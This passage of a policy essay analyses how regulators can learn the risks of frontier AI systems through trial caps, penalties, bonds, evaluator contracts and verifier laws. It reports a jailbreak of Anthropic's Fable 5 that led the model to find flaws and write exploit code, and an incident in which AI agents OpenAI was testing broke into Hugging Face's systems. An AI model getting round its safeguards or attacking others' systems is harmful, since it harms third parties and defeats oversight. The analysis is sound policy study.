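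Even after testing, a developer and an overseer may disagree about how much harm a system will do. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study how to regulate a developer whose beliefs about this are private. Their model has two periods:

1. The developer has a private belief about the harm its system will do to the public. It may agree with the regulator or be more optimistic, and the most optimistic type expects no harm at all.
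2. The developer releases the system to some number of users. A larger release does more harm if the system is bad, but it is also more likely to produce evidence.
3. Everyone sees any evidence and updates their beliefs.
4. The system then goes to more users or leaves the market.

Developers can gain from learning too. If a developer suffers some of the harm itself and is uncertain enough about it, it will run a small trial without being told to. A developer that suffers none of the harm releases the system to everyone at once.

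Economists would usually tax the harm. A tax equal to the damage leads the developer to make the right decisions if it agrees with the regulator about the risks, but the tax can fail if the developer expects less damage than the regulator does. Suppose a release would earn 100, the regulator expects it to cause 150 in damage, and the developer expects only 50. The developer expects to pay 50 in tax, so it goes ahead. The two-track penalty fails with an overconfident developer for the same reason.

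The regulator could instead tax the developer in advance, based on the regulator's own estimate of the damage. That would stop this release, but an optimistic developer might still choose too large a trial. Suppose there are 100 million households. A trial with a million users is certain to produce evidence, and a smaller trial's chance of producing it is the square root of its size as a fraction of a million. Each trial user costs society a net $100, and the evidence is worth $1 per household because it allows a better decision later. The best trial then has 250,000 users and a 50% chance of producing evidence. A developer that suffers none of the harm itself, but values the evidence at $1.50 per household because it expects good news, would choose 562,500 users even after paying the tax.

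To correct for this, the regulator would need to know how optimistic the developer is. But optimists would owe more tax, so developers would have a reason to pretend to be pessimists. The usual worry is the opposite, that developers will play down the danger.

Guerreiro and colleagues show that the regulator doesn't need to ask developers what they believe. If it expects the benefits of a full release to exceed the harm, it allows one. Otherwise, it caps the first release at the best trial size, which is 250,000 users in the example. Every developer in the model wants a trial at least that large, so they all choose the cap. The regulator then uses the trial results to decide between a full release and withdrawal. This gives the best outcome by the regulator's own estimates without revealing the developers' beliefs.

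The cap is a single rule for all developers, so it pools them instead of separating them. The trial produces evidence that neither side had before. Guerreiro and colleagues stress that it is not meant to sort developers by type.

The result assumes that developers are never more pessimistic than the regulator and that everyone sees the trial results. It also compares the cap only with taxes that charge a fixed rate per user. A tax that took all the revenue of any developer that chose the wrong number of users would work as well as the cap, but it would be much the same as a cap. The regulator judges outcomes by its own beliefs, so if those beliefs are wrong, it will set the wrong cap. The case for the cap is stronger if a developer can't owe more than its revenue, because a tax on actual harm then fails even when the developer and the regulator agree about the risk, while the cap still works.

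The most doubtful assumption for frontier AI is that a release can be reversed. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one whose weights people have downloaded. It also can't undo a serious attack by a trial user. If a release is irreversible, the regulator in Guerreiro and colleagues' economic model has a single decision, to allow or forbid it. They do have a recent example of a limited release in Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave restricted access to Mythos in April 2026. They think taxes on harm work well when developers know much more than regulators and the two sides mostly agree about the risks, and that trials become more attractive as disagreement grows.

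An overseer could also offer a limited release as a third track on the menu. Suppose it costs the developer 15 in lost sales and reveals whether the system is dangerous, after which the developer buys safeguards if it needs them. The expected cost is 15 + 30*q*, where *q* is the probability that the system is dangerous. With a penalty of 200 on the "below" track, developers that estimate this probability at between about 6% and 50% would choose the limited release. For a developer that estimates it at 15%, the expected cost is 19.5, almost the same as for the contract with lighter safeguards, but the limited release also produces evidence.

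At this penalty, a developer that puts the chance of danger at 2% would still declare "below", however mistaken it was. A penalty between about 256 and 300 would lead it to choose the trial, while developers that know their systems are safe would still declare "below". But a developer that is wrongly certain its system is safe makes the same calculation as one that is right. The overseer could get that developer to run a trial only by closing the "below" track or making it so unattractive that nobody chose it, and developers with safe systems would then need to run the trial too.

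## Few firms, repeated dealings and limited penalties

An employer that sets a piece rate badly can soon tell from how many workers leave and how much the rest produce, and can then adjust the rate. An overseer of frontier AI has only a few firms to learn from. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, people who speak of American frontier developers usually mean OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with a few others, such as Meta and Microsoft, some way behind.

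Suppose the overseer estimates how often its test catches dangerous systems by trying it on five systems known to be dangerous, one from each of five developers. The test flags three, so the best estimate of the detection rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 15% to 95%. In the two-track example, the lowest workable penalty is the cost of safeguards, 30, divided by the detection rate, so the interval for that penalty runs from about 32 to 205. If the test had flagged 3,000 of 5,000 systems, the interval would be about 49 to 51.

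The overseer could get more data by testing several models from each developer, but models change much faster than a worker's ability does. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of its hacking skills. On June 9, it launched two products built on a single new model (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to vetted cyber defenders. A report on the underlying model's capabilities would have been the same for both products. By June, an overseer also needed to know how well the safeguards worked, which a menu written in April to sort models by capability would not have covered.

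Having few developers does make some things easier, because the overseer can test every system declared "below" and study each company's finances before setting the terms.

### What rivals can reveal

The overseer could also ask developers about each other's systems, since a competitor's engineers may understand a system better than officials do. In *Regulating an Innovative Industry*, Callander and Li (2024) study a regulator that relies on competing firms for advice, and find that the regulator can learn less when there are more firms.

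In their model, the regulator decides whether to approve a new technology that may be harmful. One firm, the incumbent, dominates the existing market. Every firm has its own version of the new product, and the firm with the best version would take the whole new market. The firms know how good each version is, but the regulator doesn't. Entrants earn nothing unless the regulator approves the technology, so the entrant with the best version recommends approval even if its product is harmful. The incumbent has an existing business to lose, so it recommends approval only if it would win the new market with a product better than its old one. The regulator can trust the incumbent's recommendation, but will rarely get one if there are many firms.

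For example, suppose each new version has an even chance of being better than the existing product, and the regulator approves a version only if a firm it can trust reports good news.

| Number of firms | Chance that the best new version beats the existing product | Chance that the regulator approves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 37.5% |
| 5 | 97% | 19% |

With five firms, the new technology is nearly always an improvement, but the incumbent usually does not disclose this because a rival would get the profits.

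Callander and Li note that three or more firms could reveal everything if they all coordinated on telling the truth, because the regulator could then ignore a single liar. They consider this unlikely, since firms with nothing to gain would have to join in. The regulator in their model can't pay firms, commit in advance or ask for hard evidence. An overseer with a menu can do at least some of these things, so their result is a stronger argument against informal consultation than against menus.

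Rivals might be more useful as testers than as advisers, because a competitor would be happy to find a danger in a system declared "below". Suppose the developer has reduced the detection rate of the overseer's test to 10%, and four rivals each have an independent 20% chance of demonstrating the danger. The chance that the overseer or a rival finds it rises to 63%, and the lowest workable penalty falls from 300 to about 48.

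The rivals would probably use similar methods, so the real gain would be smaller. They also have a reason to exaggerate, so the overseer should count only demonstrations it can reproduce. Rivals can usually test a system only after its release, which may be too late. A handful of companies that all dislike strict rules might also agree not to challenge one another.

### The ratchet effect

An overseer that deals with the same few developers year after year will use what it learns from one report when it sets the next terms. Soviet factories faced this problem with their targets, and in 1980 Weitzman calculated how much it weakens a bonus. Suppose a factory earns *b* for each unit above its target, and the planners then raise the next target by a fraction λ of the excess. One more unit earns *b* now but reduces the next bonus by λ*b*, the one after by λ(1 − λ)*b*, and so on. If the factory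 discounts future income at a rate *r* per period, the extra unit is worth only

*b* × *r* / (*r* + λ).

With λ = 0.3 and *r* = 0.1, that is a quarter of *b*, so a bonus of 100 rubles motivates the factory only as much as a one-off bonus of 25 would.

Weitzman's planners follow a fixed rule. In 1985, Xavier Freixas, Roger Guesnerie and Jean Tirole instead analysed a planner that sets new terms each period based on everything it has learned. An efficient firm that reveals itself in the first period loses its information rent in the second, so the planner has to compensate it in advance to get an honest answer. If this costs too much, the planner does better to let efficient and inefficient firms choose the same terms at first.

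In the two-track example, suppose a developer that declares its system "above" must also spend another 30 on safeguards for its next system, even if that system would not otherwise need them. Honesty now costs the developer 60, so the lowest workable penalty doubles from 50 to 60 / 0.6 = 100. If the admission affects five later systems, the penalty must be at least 300. An overseer that pays a bonus instead must also double it, which raises the expected cost from 30 to 60 per dangerous system.

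The overseer can reduce this effect by treating developers it catches at least as harshly as those that confess. If a flagged developer must also buy safeguards for its next system, hiding the danger costs 0.6 × (*F* + 30) on average, and a penalty of 70 is enough.

The overseer could also promise to judge each new system afresh. But a developer's next model is rarely less capable than its last, so the overseer would be promising to ignore good evidence of danger. Developers may doubt that any government would keep such a promise.

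### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, 2026, three days after their launch, and Anthropic took both offline. Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 on July 1. If the government acted because Anthropic had been open about what its models could do, other developers have a reason to be less open.

Anthropic had disclosed a lot. Its launch post said that Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity abilities of any model in the world and that, without safeguards, people could use such abilities to cause serious damage. It also said that Anthropic probably could not rule out a *universal jailbreak* (a technique that gets round a model's safeguards across a wide range of requests), and that AISI had already made progress towards one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable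 5* (2026) adds that the US government had helped test the safeguards before the launch. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company says that Anthropic had notified the government of the planned release several times and that officials had not objected.

The immediate trigger was a report by Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, whose researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive described the problem to the Treasury secretary on June 11. The next day, officials told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was minor. That evening, the Commerce Department required a licence for any foreign national to use either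 model. Because Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities, it blocked access for everyone.

Officials had other complaints. Herrera and Nolan cite reports that the National Security Agency wanted emergency controls even before Fable's launch. Anthropic had given officials a list of 111 organisations that would get access to Mythos, then added about 50 more after the officials had approved it. The company was also in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, denied that this dispute played a part. He blamed Anthropic's refusal to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Fortune, 2026).

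Disclosure alone probably did not cause the order, because the government had known about Mythos-level hacking skills since April and acted only after an outsider reported a problem with the safeguards. But Anthropic's reputation for capability may have influenced which models the government restricted. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's tests. The government did not restrict those models. A developer that had said less about its model might have avoided restriction too, though a single episode with so many possible causes can't show this.

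Developers did not visibly share less in response. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and two weeks after the order OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 for officials. But both had just seen what the government could do to a company that resisted, so their cooperation is weak evidence of whether they would volunteer bad news that officials could not otherwise find.

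The episode is clearer evidence about commitment. President Trump stated in a June 2 executive order that none of its provisions authorized mandatory licensing of new AI models, but ten days later Anthropic needed a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that the government did not publish the licensing order, its reasons or its legal basis. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was still unclear which models the government's unpublished framework covers.

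A menu works only if developers know the terms before they choose and expect the government to keep to them even after it learns something alarming. A statute would help, because developers could ask a court to enforce it. Anthropic, itself a developer, supports a power to block unsafe releases under a clear statutory process. But legislatures can amend statutes, and a government might still use broad national security powers against a developer that had followed the menu exactly.

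### Ceilings on penalties

A fine of twice a developer's assets deters it no more than a fine equal to them. In 1986, the legal scholar Steven Shavell analysed this as the *judgment-proof problem*: people and companies that can't pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to prevent it. Suppose a company with $100 million has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million, but the company's expected loss is only $1 million, so it would spend no more than that to remove a risk that society would pay up to $100 million to remove. The company also has little reason to buy liability insurance, which would mostly protect other people.

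Large AI developers are rich, but the law may limit what they have to pay. A draft federal bill described in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) would fine developers with more than $500 million in revenue $1 million per violation. The EU's maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide revenue, or $1.5 billion for a company with revenue of $50 billion.

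| Maximum penalty | Expected penalty if the test catches 60% of dangerous systems | Expected penalty if it catches 10% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $600,000 | $100,000 |
| $1.5 billion | $900 million | $150 million |

A developer gains from reporting a danger only if reporting costs less than the expected penalty for hiding it. If safeguards cost $30 million, as in the two-track example, a penalty of $1 million per violation is far too small. To match that cost, the overseer would have to count one false declaration as 50 separate violations at the higher detection rate, or 300 at the lower one. The EU's maximum penalty is large enough at either rate.

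But reporting a danger may cost the company much more than $30 million. If the report delays a product that brings in a fifth of its $50 billion annual revenue by one month, the company loses about $830 million in sales. Even the EU's maximum fine would then barely be enough to deter the company from hiding the danger at a detection rate of 60%, and it would be far too small at 10%.

The penalty a menu needs depends on what honesty costs the developer and how likely the overseer is to catch a lie, not on how much damage the system could do. This helps if the later signal is a test. But if the overseer has no useful test, it may be able to punish a false report only after a catastrophe. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, the penalty would have to be $30 billion to get a developer to spend $30 million on safeguards, and the developer might not be able to pay it.

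### Insurance, bonds and market access

A government could require developers to insure against the harm they might cause. The insurer would then have a financial reason to examine each system before setting a premium. If it can't tell dangerous systems from safe ones and charges every developer the same, insurance makes the problem worse, because the developer no longer pays even the part of the damage that it could afford. Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers have recently tried to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies, and link this to uncertainty and disagreement about the risks. A flaw in one widely used model could lead to claims from thousands of customers at once, and neither developers nor insurers have enough money to cover a loss of trillions of dollars. A government guarantee would pay the victims, but taxpayers would bear the risk.

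The overseer could instead ask for a *bond*, a deposit that the developer forfeits if a later test flags its system. This ensures that the money is there when the overseer wants to collect it. But tying up money is expensive, and it costs the developer of a safe system as much as the developer of a dangerous one. Suppose it costs 8% of the bond per year, after any interest the bond earns. If the overseer holds a bond of *F* for a year and the test catches only 10% of dangerous systems, the conditions for honesty become:

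- Dangerous system: (0.1 + 0.08)*F* ≥ 30, so *F* must be at least 167.
- Safe system: (0.05 + 0.08)*F* ≤ 30, so *F* must be at most 231.

An ordinary penalty worked anywhere from 300 to 600. A bond can be smaller because the cost of holding it also discourages false declarations, but the overseer has less room for error, since the highest workable amount is only 1.4 times the lowest rather than twice. Even the smallest workable bond costs the developer of a safe system about 22 on average, not much less than the safeguards would.

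Evidence of danger may take longer than a year to appear. If the overseer holds the bond for three years, the range shrinks to between 88 and 103, and the average cost to the developer of a safe system is at least 26. Developers must also trust the overseer to return the money, which may require an independent body to hold it. No developer could raise a bond large enough to cover a catastrophe.

Losing access to the market can cost a developer more than a fine. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue would lose about $2.6 billion if it could sell nothing for 19 days, roughly the length of Fable 5's suspension, though Anthropic kept selling its other models during that time. Herrera and Nolan describe the June controls as an existential threat to Anthropic, which was preparing to go public and which investors had recently valued at $965 billion. Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance,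 explains in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026) that under the draft federal bill, an attorney general could ask a court to block a product that independent verifiers found too dangerous.

In the two-track example, the developer would lose 100 if it lost the release. That is enough to make honesty worthwhile if the test catches at least 30% of dangerous systems. If an admission also brings safeguards for the next system, the test has to catch at least 60%.

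A ban also hurts customers, including the security teams that use these models to find flaws before attackers do. The more people depend on a model, the more reluctant a government may be to keep it off the market, and a developer that expects a ban to be lifted quickly has less to fear from it. A failing company has little future income to lose, so it may not fear a ban at all and might gamble on a dangerous release.

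Timing matters most for catastrophic harm. *Regulation with Experimentation*, which compares liability, withdrawal and prior authorisation, treats withdrawal as a response to bad news that builds up after a product is introduced. Withdrawal is little use if the first bad news is the catastrophe. Refusing permission before release avoids this problem, but the overseer must then decide using the evidence available before release, much of which comes from the developer.

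## Evaluators have private information too

In the examples so far, the overseer's later test either flags a system or passes it. In practice, an evaluator runs the test. The evaluator knows how good it is at finding dangerous abilities, how hard it looked this time, and what it found, but the overseer does not. Contract terms that make the evaluator report its findings honestly may do nothing to ensure that it is skilled or that it tried.

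### Skill

Suppose 20% of systems are dangerous, and an overseer wants to hire only evaluators that can tell which ones. It pays $20,000 for each verdict that later proves right and charges $40,000 for each that proves wrong. A skilled evaluator that is right 95% of the time can expect to earn $17,000 per system. But an evaluator that knows nothing about testing can call every system safe, be right 80% of the time, and expect to earn $8,000 per system (0.8 × $20,000 − 0.2 × $40,000).

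The overseer can prevent this by charging $100,000 when an evaluator calls a dangerous system safe.

| Expected earnings per system | $40,000 charge for any mistake | $100,000 charge for a missed danger |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled evaluator | $17,000 | $16,400 |
| Knows nothing, always answers "safe" | $8,000 | −$4,000 |
| Knows nothing, always answers "dangerous" | −$28,000 | −$28,000 |

With the higher charge, only the skilled evaluator gains by taking the job. But the bet, like the piece rate in Bonn, sorts evaluators by how good they think they are.

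Such a bet can't attract everyone with real knowledge. *Only Valuable Experts Can Be Valued* (Babaioff, Blumrosen and colleagues, 2011) starts from Wojciech Olszewski and Alvaro Sandroni's 2007 result that if a contract guarantees informed experts a profit whatever they have learned, an uninformed expert can guarantee itself one too. For example, an evaluator might study a system for weeks and conclude that the chance of danger is 20%. It would refuse the bet with the higher charge, because its best answer, "safe", loses $4,000 on average. If the overseer improved the terms enough to attract it, an evaluator that had done no work would accept too, since it also thinks the chance is 20%.

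Babaioff and colleagues answer that the overseer loses nothing by turning away an expert whose conclusion matches what the overseer already believed. Roughly speaking, screening can work if the set of beliefs that informed experts might hold has a gap where the uninformed belief would be. The exact conditions concern the set's convexity. The bet with the higher charge attracts evaluators that put the chance of danger below about 17% or above about 67%. This gap is wide enough to exclude an evaluator that has learned that the chance is 40%, which the overseer might want to know. With a suitable scoring rule, the overseer could turn away only evaluators with estimates close to 20%.

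Without such a gap, fines may not help. *Redeeming Falsifiability?* (2023) describes another result by Olszewski and Sandroni, in which an expert receives a lump sum for a falsifiable theory and pays a fine if the data contradict it. This contract can't separate informed experts from uninformed ones, however large the fine and however much data the overseer collects.

An overseer may also need to choose between several competent evaluators without knowing what their research would cost. Braverman and Oshri (2014), in *Contracting Experts With Unknown Cost Structures*, combine a scoring rule with an auction. The best evaluator wins the contract, and the overseer does as well as if it employed the second-best evaluator at cost. If the best evaluator's work would be worth $500,000 to the overseer after costs and the second-best's $400,000, the overseer gains $400,000 and the winner keeps the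 remaining $100,000. The gap between the best and second-best evaluators could be large in AI, where few organisations can test frontier systems well.

### Effort

A skilled evaluator may still not investigate thoroughly. Joel Demski and David Sappington called this problem *delegated expertise* in 1987. The overseer hires an expert to gather information but can't see the work or its results, so the pay has to encourage the expert both to investigate and to use the findings properly.

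Suppose a thorough search costs an evaluator $50,000 more than a quick one, and finds 80% of dangerous systems instead of 20%. On a flat fee, the evaluator saves $50,000 by doing the quick search and can then report truthfully that it found nothing. Paying extra for any report of danger would just produce warnings from evaluators that had not looked. The extra pay has to depend on something the evaluator can't simply assert, such as a demonstration that the overseer can repeat or a later signal. If 20% of systems are dangerous, the overseer could choose between two schemes:

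- **A bonus for each danger the evaluator demonstrates.** A thorough search raises the chance of finding one from 4% to 16%, so the bonus must be at least $50,000 / 0.12, or about $417,000.
- **A penalty for each danger it misses.** If later evidence exposes 60% of missed dangers, a thorough search lowers the chance of a penalty from 9.6% to 2.4%. The penalty must be at least $50,000 / 0.072, or about $694,000.

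If only 2% of systems are dangerous, both amounts are ten times as large, and many evaluators could not pay a penalty of $7 million. The overseer could avoid this by secretly planting systems that it knows to be dangerous. If one in ten systems an evaluator tests is a plant, a bonus of about $833,000 for catching it is enough, however rare real dangers are. But there are only a few frontier developers, so an evaluator might easily recognise a plant.

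*Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States* (2025) examines what a principal can get an expert to learn when the contract can depend on only part of the truth. In the simplest case, with two possibilities and two results, a signal provides better incentives when the likelihood ratios of its two results are further apart. In the original two-track test, a dangerous system is 12 times as likely as a safe one to be flagged and 0.42 times as likely to get a clean result. If the test catches only 10% of dangerous systems, the ratios are closer together, at 2 and 0.95. A weak test is therefore a poor basis for paying evaluators as well as for penalizing developers.

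The overseer could also pay a second evaluator to check the first. *Clause for Concern*, by Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues, models a principal who receives a free first signal and can then buy a second opinion. In one example, a customer can easily check whether AI-written code compiles, or pay a programmer to read it.

The cost of a second opinion can cancel out its benefit. In another of their examples, an agent's effort costs 1 and is worth 2 to the principal. The free signal carries no information about effort, and a second opinion that reveals the effort costs 1. The principal has to spend 1 on the agent and 1 on the second opinion, so it gains nothing.

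Checking at random is cheaper. The principal could buy the second opinion half the time, pay the agent 2 whenever that opinion confirms the effort, and keep 0.5 on average. If it checks one time in a hundred and pays 100, it keeps 0.99 on average. It can always do slightly better by checking less often and promising more, so there is no best contract. Garbuz and colleagues show that a best contract does exist if the principal is not allowed to pay more for a checked result than for an unchecked one.

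An overseer of AI evaluators could save money by focusing its checks on reports that a powerful model failed every test, since reports that demonstrate a danger hardly need checking.

Another option, which requires no later signal, is to hire two evaluators and pay them more when their findings agree. If both look hard, they will usually find the same thing. But they will also agree if neither looks and both report that the system is safe.

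### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The most relevant field evidence on whether evaluators report honestly comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, where many industrial plants have to hire an outside auditor to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) found that when plants chose and paid their own auditors, the auditors reported only 7% of plants above the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), although 59% were. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit.

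Working with the state regulator, the researchers randomly selected about half of 473 plants for a new system, which ran for two years and had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
3. Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the measurements, which the researchers called back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the back-checks.

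Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met a pollution standard. The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

None of the four parts relied on self-selection. Plants could not choose their auditor, and auditors could not choose between pay schemes. Auditing firms could choose only whether to accept the work, and this does not explain the result, because firms that worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one. An overseer could offer a menu of accuracy pay and a flat fee, since careful auditors have more to gain from accuracy pay, but the experiment did not test this. It shows that an overseer can get much more honest findings by giving every evaluator the same well-designed contract.

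The experiment can't separate the effects of the four parts, because the treated plants got most of them together. Gujarat later adopted random assignment as a general policy. AI evaluations would be harder to back-check than chimney readings, because two competent teams can get different results from the same model by using different prompts or tools. The overseer would have to pay evaluators for getting close to the results of a better test, or for finding dangers that other testers can reproduce, instead of for simply agreeing with a back-check.

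### Collusion

A plant in Gujarat could hire a more lenient auditor the following year, so it did not need to bribe its current one. Jean Tirole analysed deals of this kind in 1986, in a model with a principal, an agent and a supervisor. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of the agent's type and can hide this proof but not forge it. The agent will pay the supervisor to hide it if disclosure would cost the agent more than the bribe.

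Suppose an evaluator discovers that a system in the two-track example is dangerous. If reporting this would force the developer to spend $30 million on safeguards, the developer would pay up to $30 million for the evaluator's silence. Tirole's solution is for the principal to outbid the agent, which here means paying the evaluator at least $30 million for proof of danger. If 20% of systems are dangerous and the evaluator finds 80% of them, this costs an average of 0.2 × 0.8 × $30 million = $4.8 million per system.

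The overseer can offer a smaller reward if secret payments are difficult. If the evaluator values each dollar of a disguised favour at only 50 cents, the overseer needs to offer only $15 million. The overseer could also reduce what the developer gains from the evaluator's silence, for example by subsidising safeguards. But if the evaluator can exaggerate, a large reward for finding danger could lead it to invent dangers or threaten to.

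Random assignment makes collusion harder, because a developer can't promise future work to an evaluator that it doesn't choose. But in AI, the same few evaluators and developers would keep meeting even if the overseer assigned them at random, and they might exchange favours over several years. A developer also controls access to its systems, which evaluators may value as much as money.

### METR's inquiry at OpenAI

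In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later let two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, investigate on its premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation.

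METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the dates the inquiry covered, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, one of them at OpenAI's request. The inquiry did not cover the quality of OpenAI's own investigation, its planned fixes or the effectiveness of its safeguards. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report except the broad scope and terms of the engagement.

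The credits probably mattered more because METR depended on them than because they rewarded it. METR could use them only for the investigation, and it needed them to get through more than a thousand very long transcripts. It relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyse the transcripts. Stan (2026) points out in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that this model came from the same family as one involved in the attack. METR acknowledges that it could not rule out deception by the AI agents doing the analysis, though it found no specific case of it.

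METR also discloses a conflict of interest unrelated to payment. It depends on good relationships with companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders into future investigations. These concerns affected some of its drafting, editing and redaction decisions, although METR stands by its main claims.

METR's report was not a whitewash. METR reported that about 700 agents took part in the attack, and that OpenAI had made no redactions important to METR's conclusions beyond those noted in the report. OpenAI also invited the investigators back twice and gave them much more data after they pointed out gaps. METR disclosed many of the inquiry's limits, but an outsider still can't tell what another team would have found with broader access or an independent budget. And since OpenAI chose to invite the investigators, the inquiry is poor evidence of what a developer with more to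 hide would allow.

### Who would check the verifiers

A California law and a federal bill would set standards for outside evaluators, which both measures call independent verification organizations.

California's governor signed Senate Bill 813 on September 9, 2026. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, describes it as a voluntary framework that takes effect on January 1. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to write the rules for designating verifiers and for suspending or ending their designations.

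The federal bill is H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists sponsors from both parties. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to retain a licensed verifier. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would issue the licences.

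| | SB 813 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Law; designation rules due by 2028 | Introduced July 23, 2026; still before two House committees in early September |
| Who chooses the verifier | The developer, if it wants one | The developer, from those with a licence |
| Who pays | The developer may pay market rates, but payment can't depend on the result | The bill has the developer retain the verifier but does not set rules for its fee |
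| What follows from a wrong report | The state may end the designation for a material misrepresentation | The verifier can lose its licence if models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected |

The FRONTIER Act would separately require a yearly compliance audit, which would apply to smaller developers too. The developer would also hire this auditor but could not make the fee depend on the audit's findings. The bill leaves licensed verifiers' conflicts of interest and funding disclosures to rules that the Commerce Department would write.

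California passed a companion law, Assembly Bill 1405. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the law requires a state registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and bars unregistered auditors from doing the audits it covers after that date. OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared California would create a separate system of standards.

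A ban on result-dependent fees stops a developer from paying more for a favourable verdict, but the developer can still hire a different verifier next time, which was the main way plants could influence their auditors in Gujarat. Read literally, such a ban might also prevent a developer from paying a verifier for accuracy. The overseer could pay an accuracy bonus itself, but neither measure creates one.

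The FRONTIER Act would make findings harder to hide than SB 813 would. Verifiers would have to send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, and describe any important limits on their access. If new information undermined an earlier report, they would have seven days to submit another. The Under Secretary could also order a further assessment to reproduce or validate the verifiers' findings. This resembles a back-check, although the bill does not require these assessments to be random or frequent.

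The penalty for a wrong report is less certain to work. The bill protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct. Victims would have to prove that misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The threat of losing the licence therefore has to provide most of the incentive. If a licence is worth $20 million in future profit, and a lenient report has a 10% chance of losing the verifier that licence, the expected loss is $2 million. If a strict report would lose the verifier a client worth $3 million, the verifier does better by being lenient.

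A verifier could keep its licence after a failure if it had reported the problem and recommended adequate fixes that the developer did not make. This gives verifiers a reason to report problems, but also a reason to list every conceivable weakness. An overseer that receives fifty warnings in each report may struggle to tell which ones the verifier takes seriously.

### Regulatory markets

The FRONTIER Act resembles an older proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In their *regulatory markets*, the government sets the outcomes that AI companies must achieve and licenses private regulators. Each company must buy regulation from one of these regulators, which compete to find cheaper and better ways of achieving the outcomes. The government checks the regulators' results and can withdraw their licences.

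Hadfield and Clark hoped that private regulators would attract more technical talent and adapt faster than a government agency. However, private regulators could compete by being lenient. A company's choice of regulator might then reveal its type, since a company with something to hide has more reason to pick a lax one. But an overseer that could tell which regulators were lax should withdraw their licences instead of using those regulators to sort companies.

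In a 2023 paper, Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han modelled how a government should reward private regulators. They compared a bounty, which a regulator earns only by catching unsafe behaviour, with a "vigilant incentive", which the government pays unless it finds that the regulator missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught.

Bounties can fail because companies adapt to the regulator they face. Suppose careful regulation costs 5, and companies behave safely under a careful regulator but recklessly under a careless one. The careful regulator has nothing to catch, and the careless one doesn't catch the recklessness. Neither earns a bounty, so the careful regulator ends up 5 worse off than the careless one, even if the bounty is 1,000.

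Now suppose the government pays each regulator 20 and takes the money back if it discovers a missed danger, which it does 60% of the time. The careful regulator earns 20 − 5 = 15, and the careless one earns 0.4 × 20 = 8 on average. Careful regulators earn more than careless ones whenever the payment is above 5 / 0.6, or about 8.3. Bova and colleagues reached their conclusion with evolutionary game theory, in which companies and regulators gradually copy strategies that do well, and did not test it on real regulators.

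Their result qualifies the case for paying evaluators a bonus for each danger they find. A bonus works when a system's danger is fixed before the evaluator arrives, but it rewards vigilance poorly when companies behave well because they expect a careful evaluation. The FRONTIER Act's rule on licences is closer to a vigilant incentive, because a verifier keeps its licence unless it misses a failure. Either way, the government has to discover the misses, so it would still need some testing capacity independent of the developers and the evaluators they hire. If it finds only 10% of the misses, the payment in the example must be at least 50.

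## Current AI rules and proposals, examined as menus

No government has offered frontier developers a menu designed to reveal what their systems can do. Some laws and proposals do give developers choices, though, and a choice can be informative even if nobody planned it that way. Four questions help to judge how much an overseer could learn from each scheme:

1. Does the developer have a real choice?
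2. Would a developer with a dangerous system choose differently from one with a safe system?
3. Does a later signal check the choice?
4. Are the consequences of a false choice large enough to deter it?

### Fryer's choice between transparency and liability

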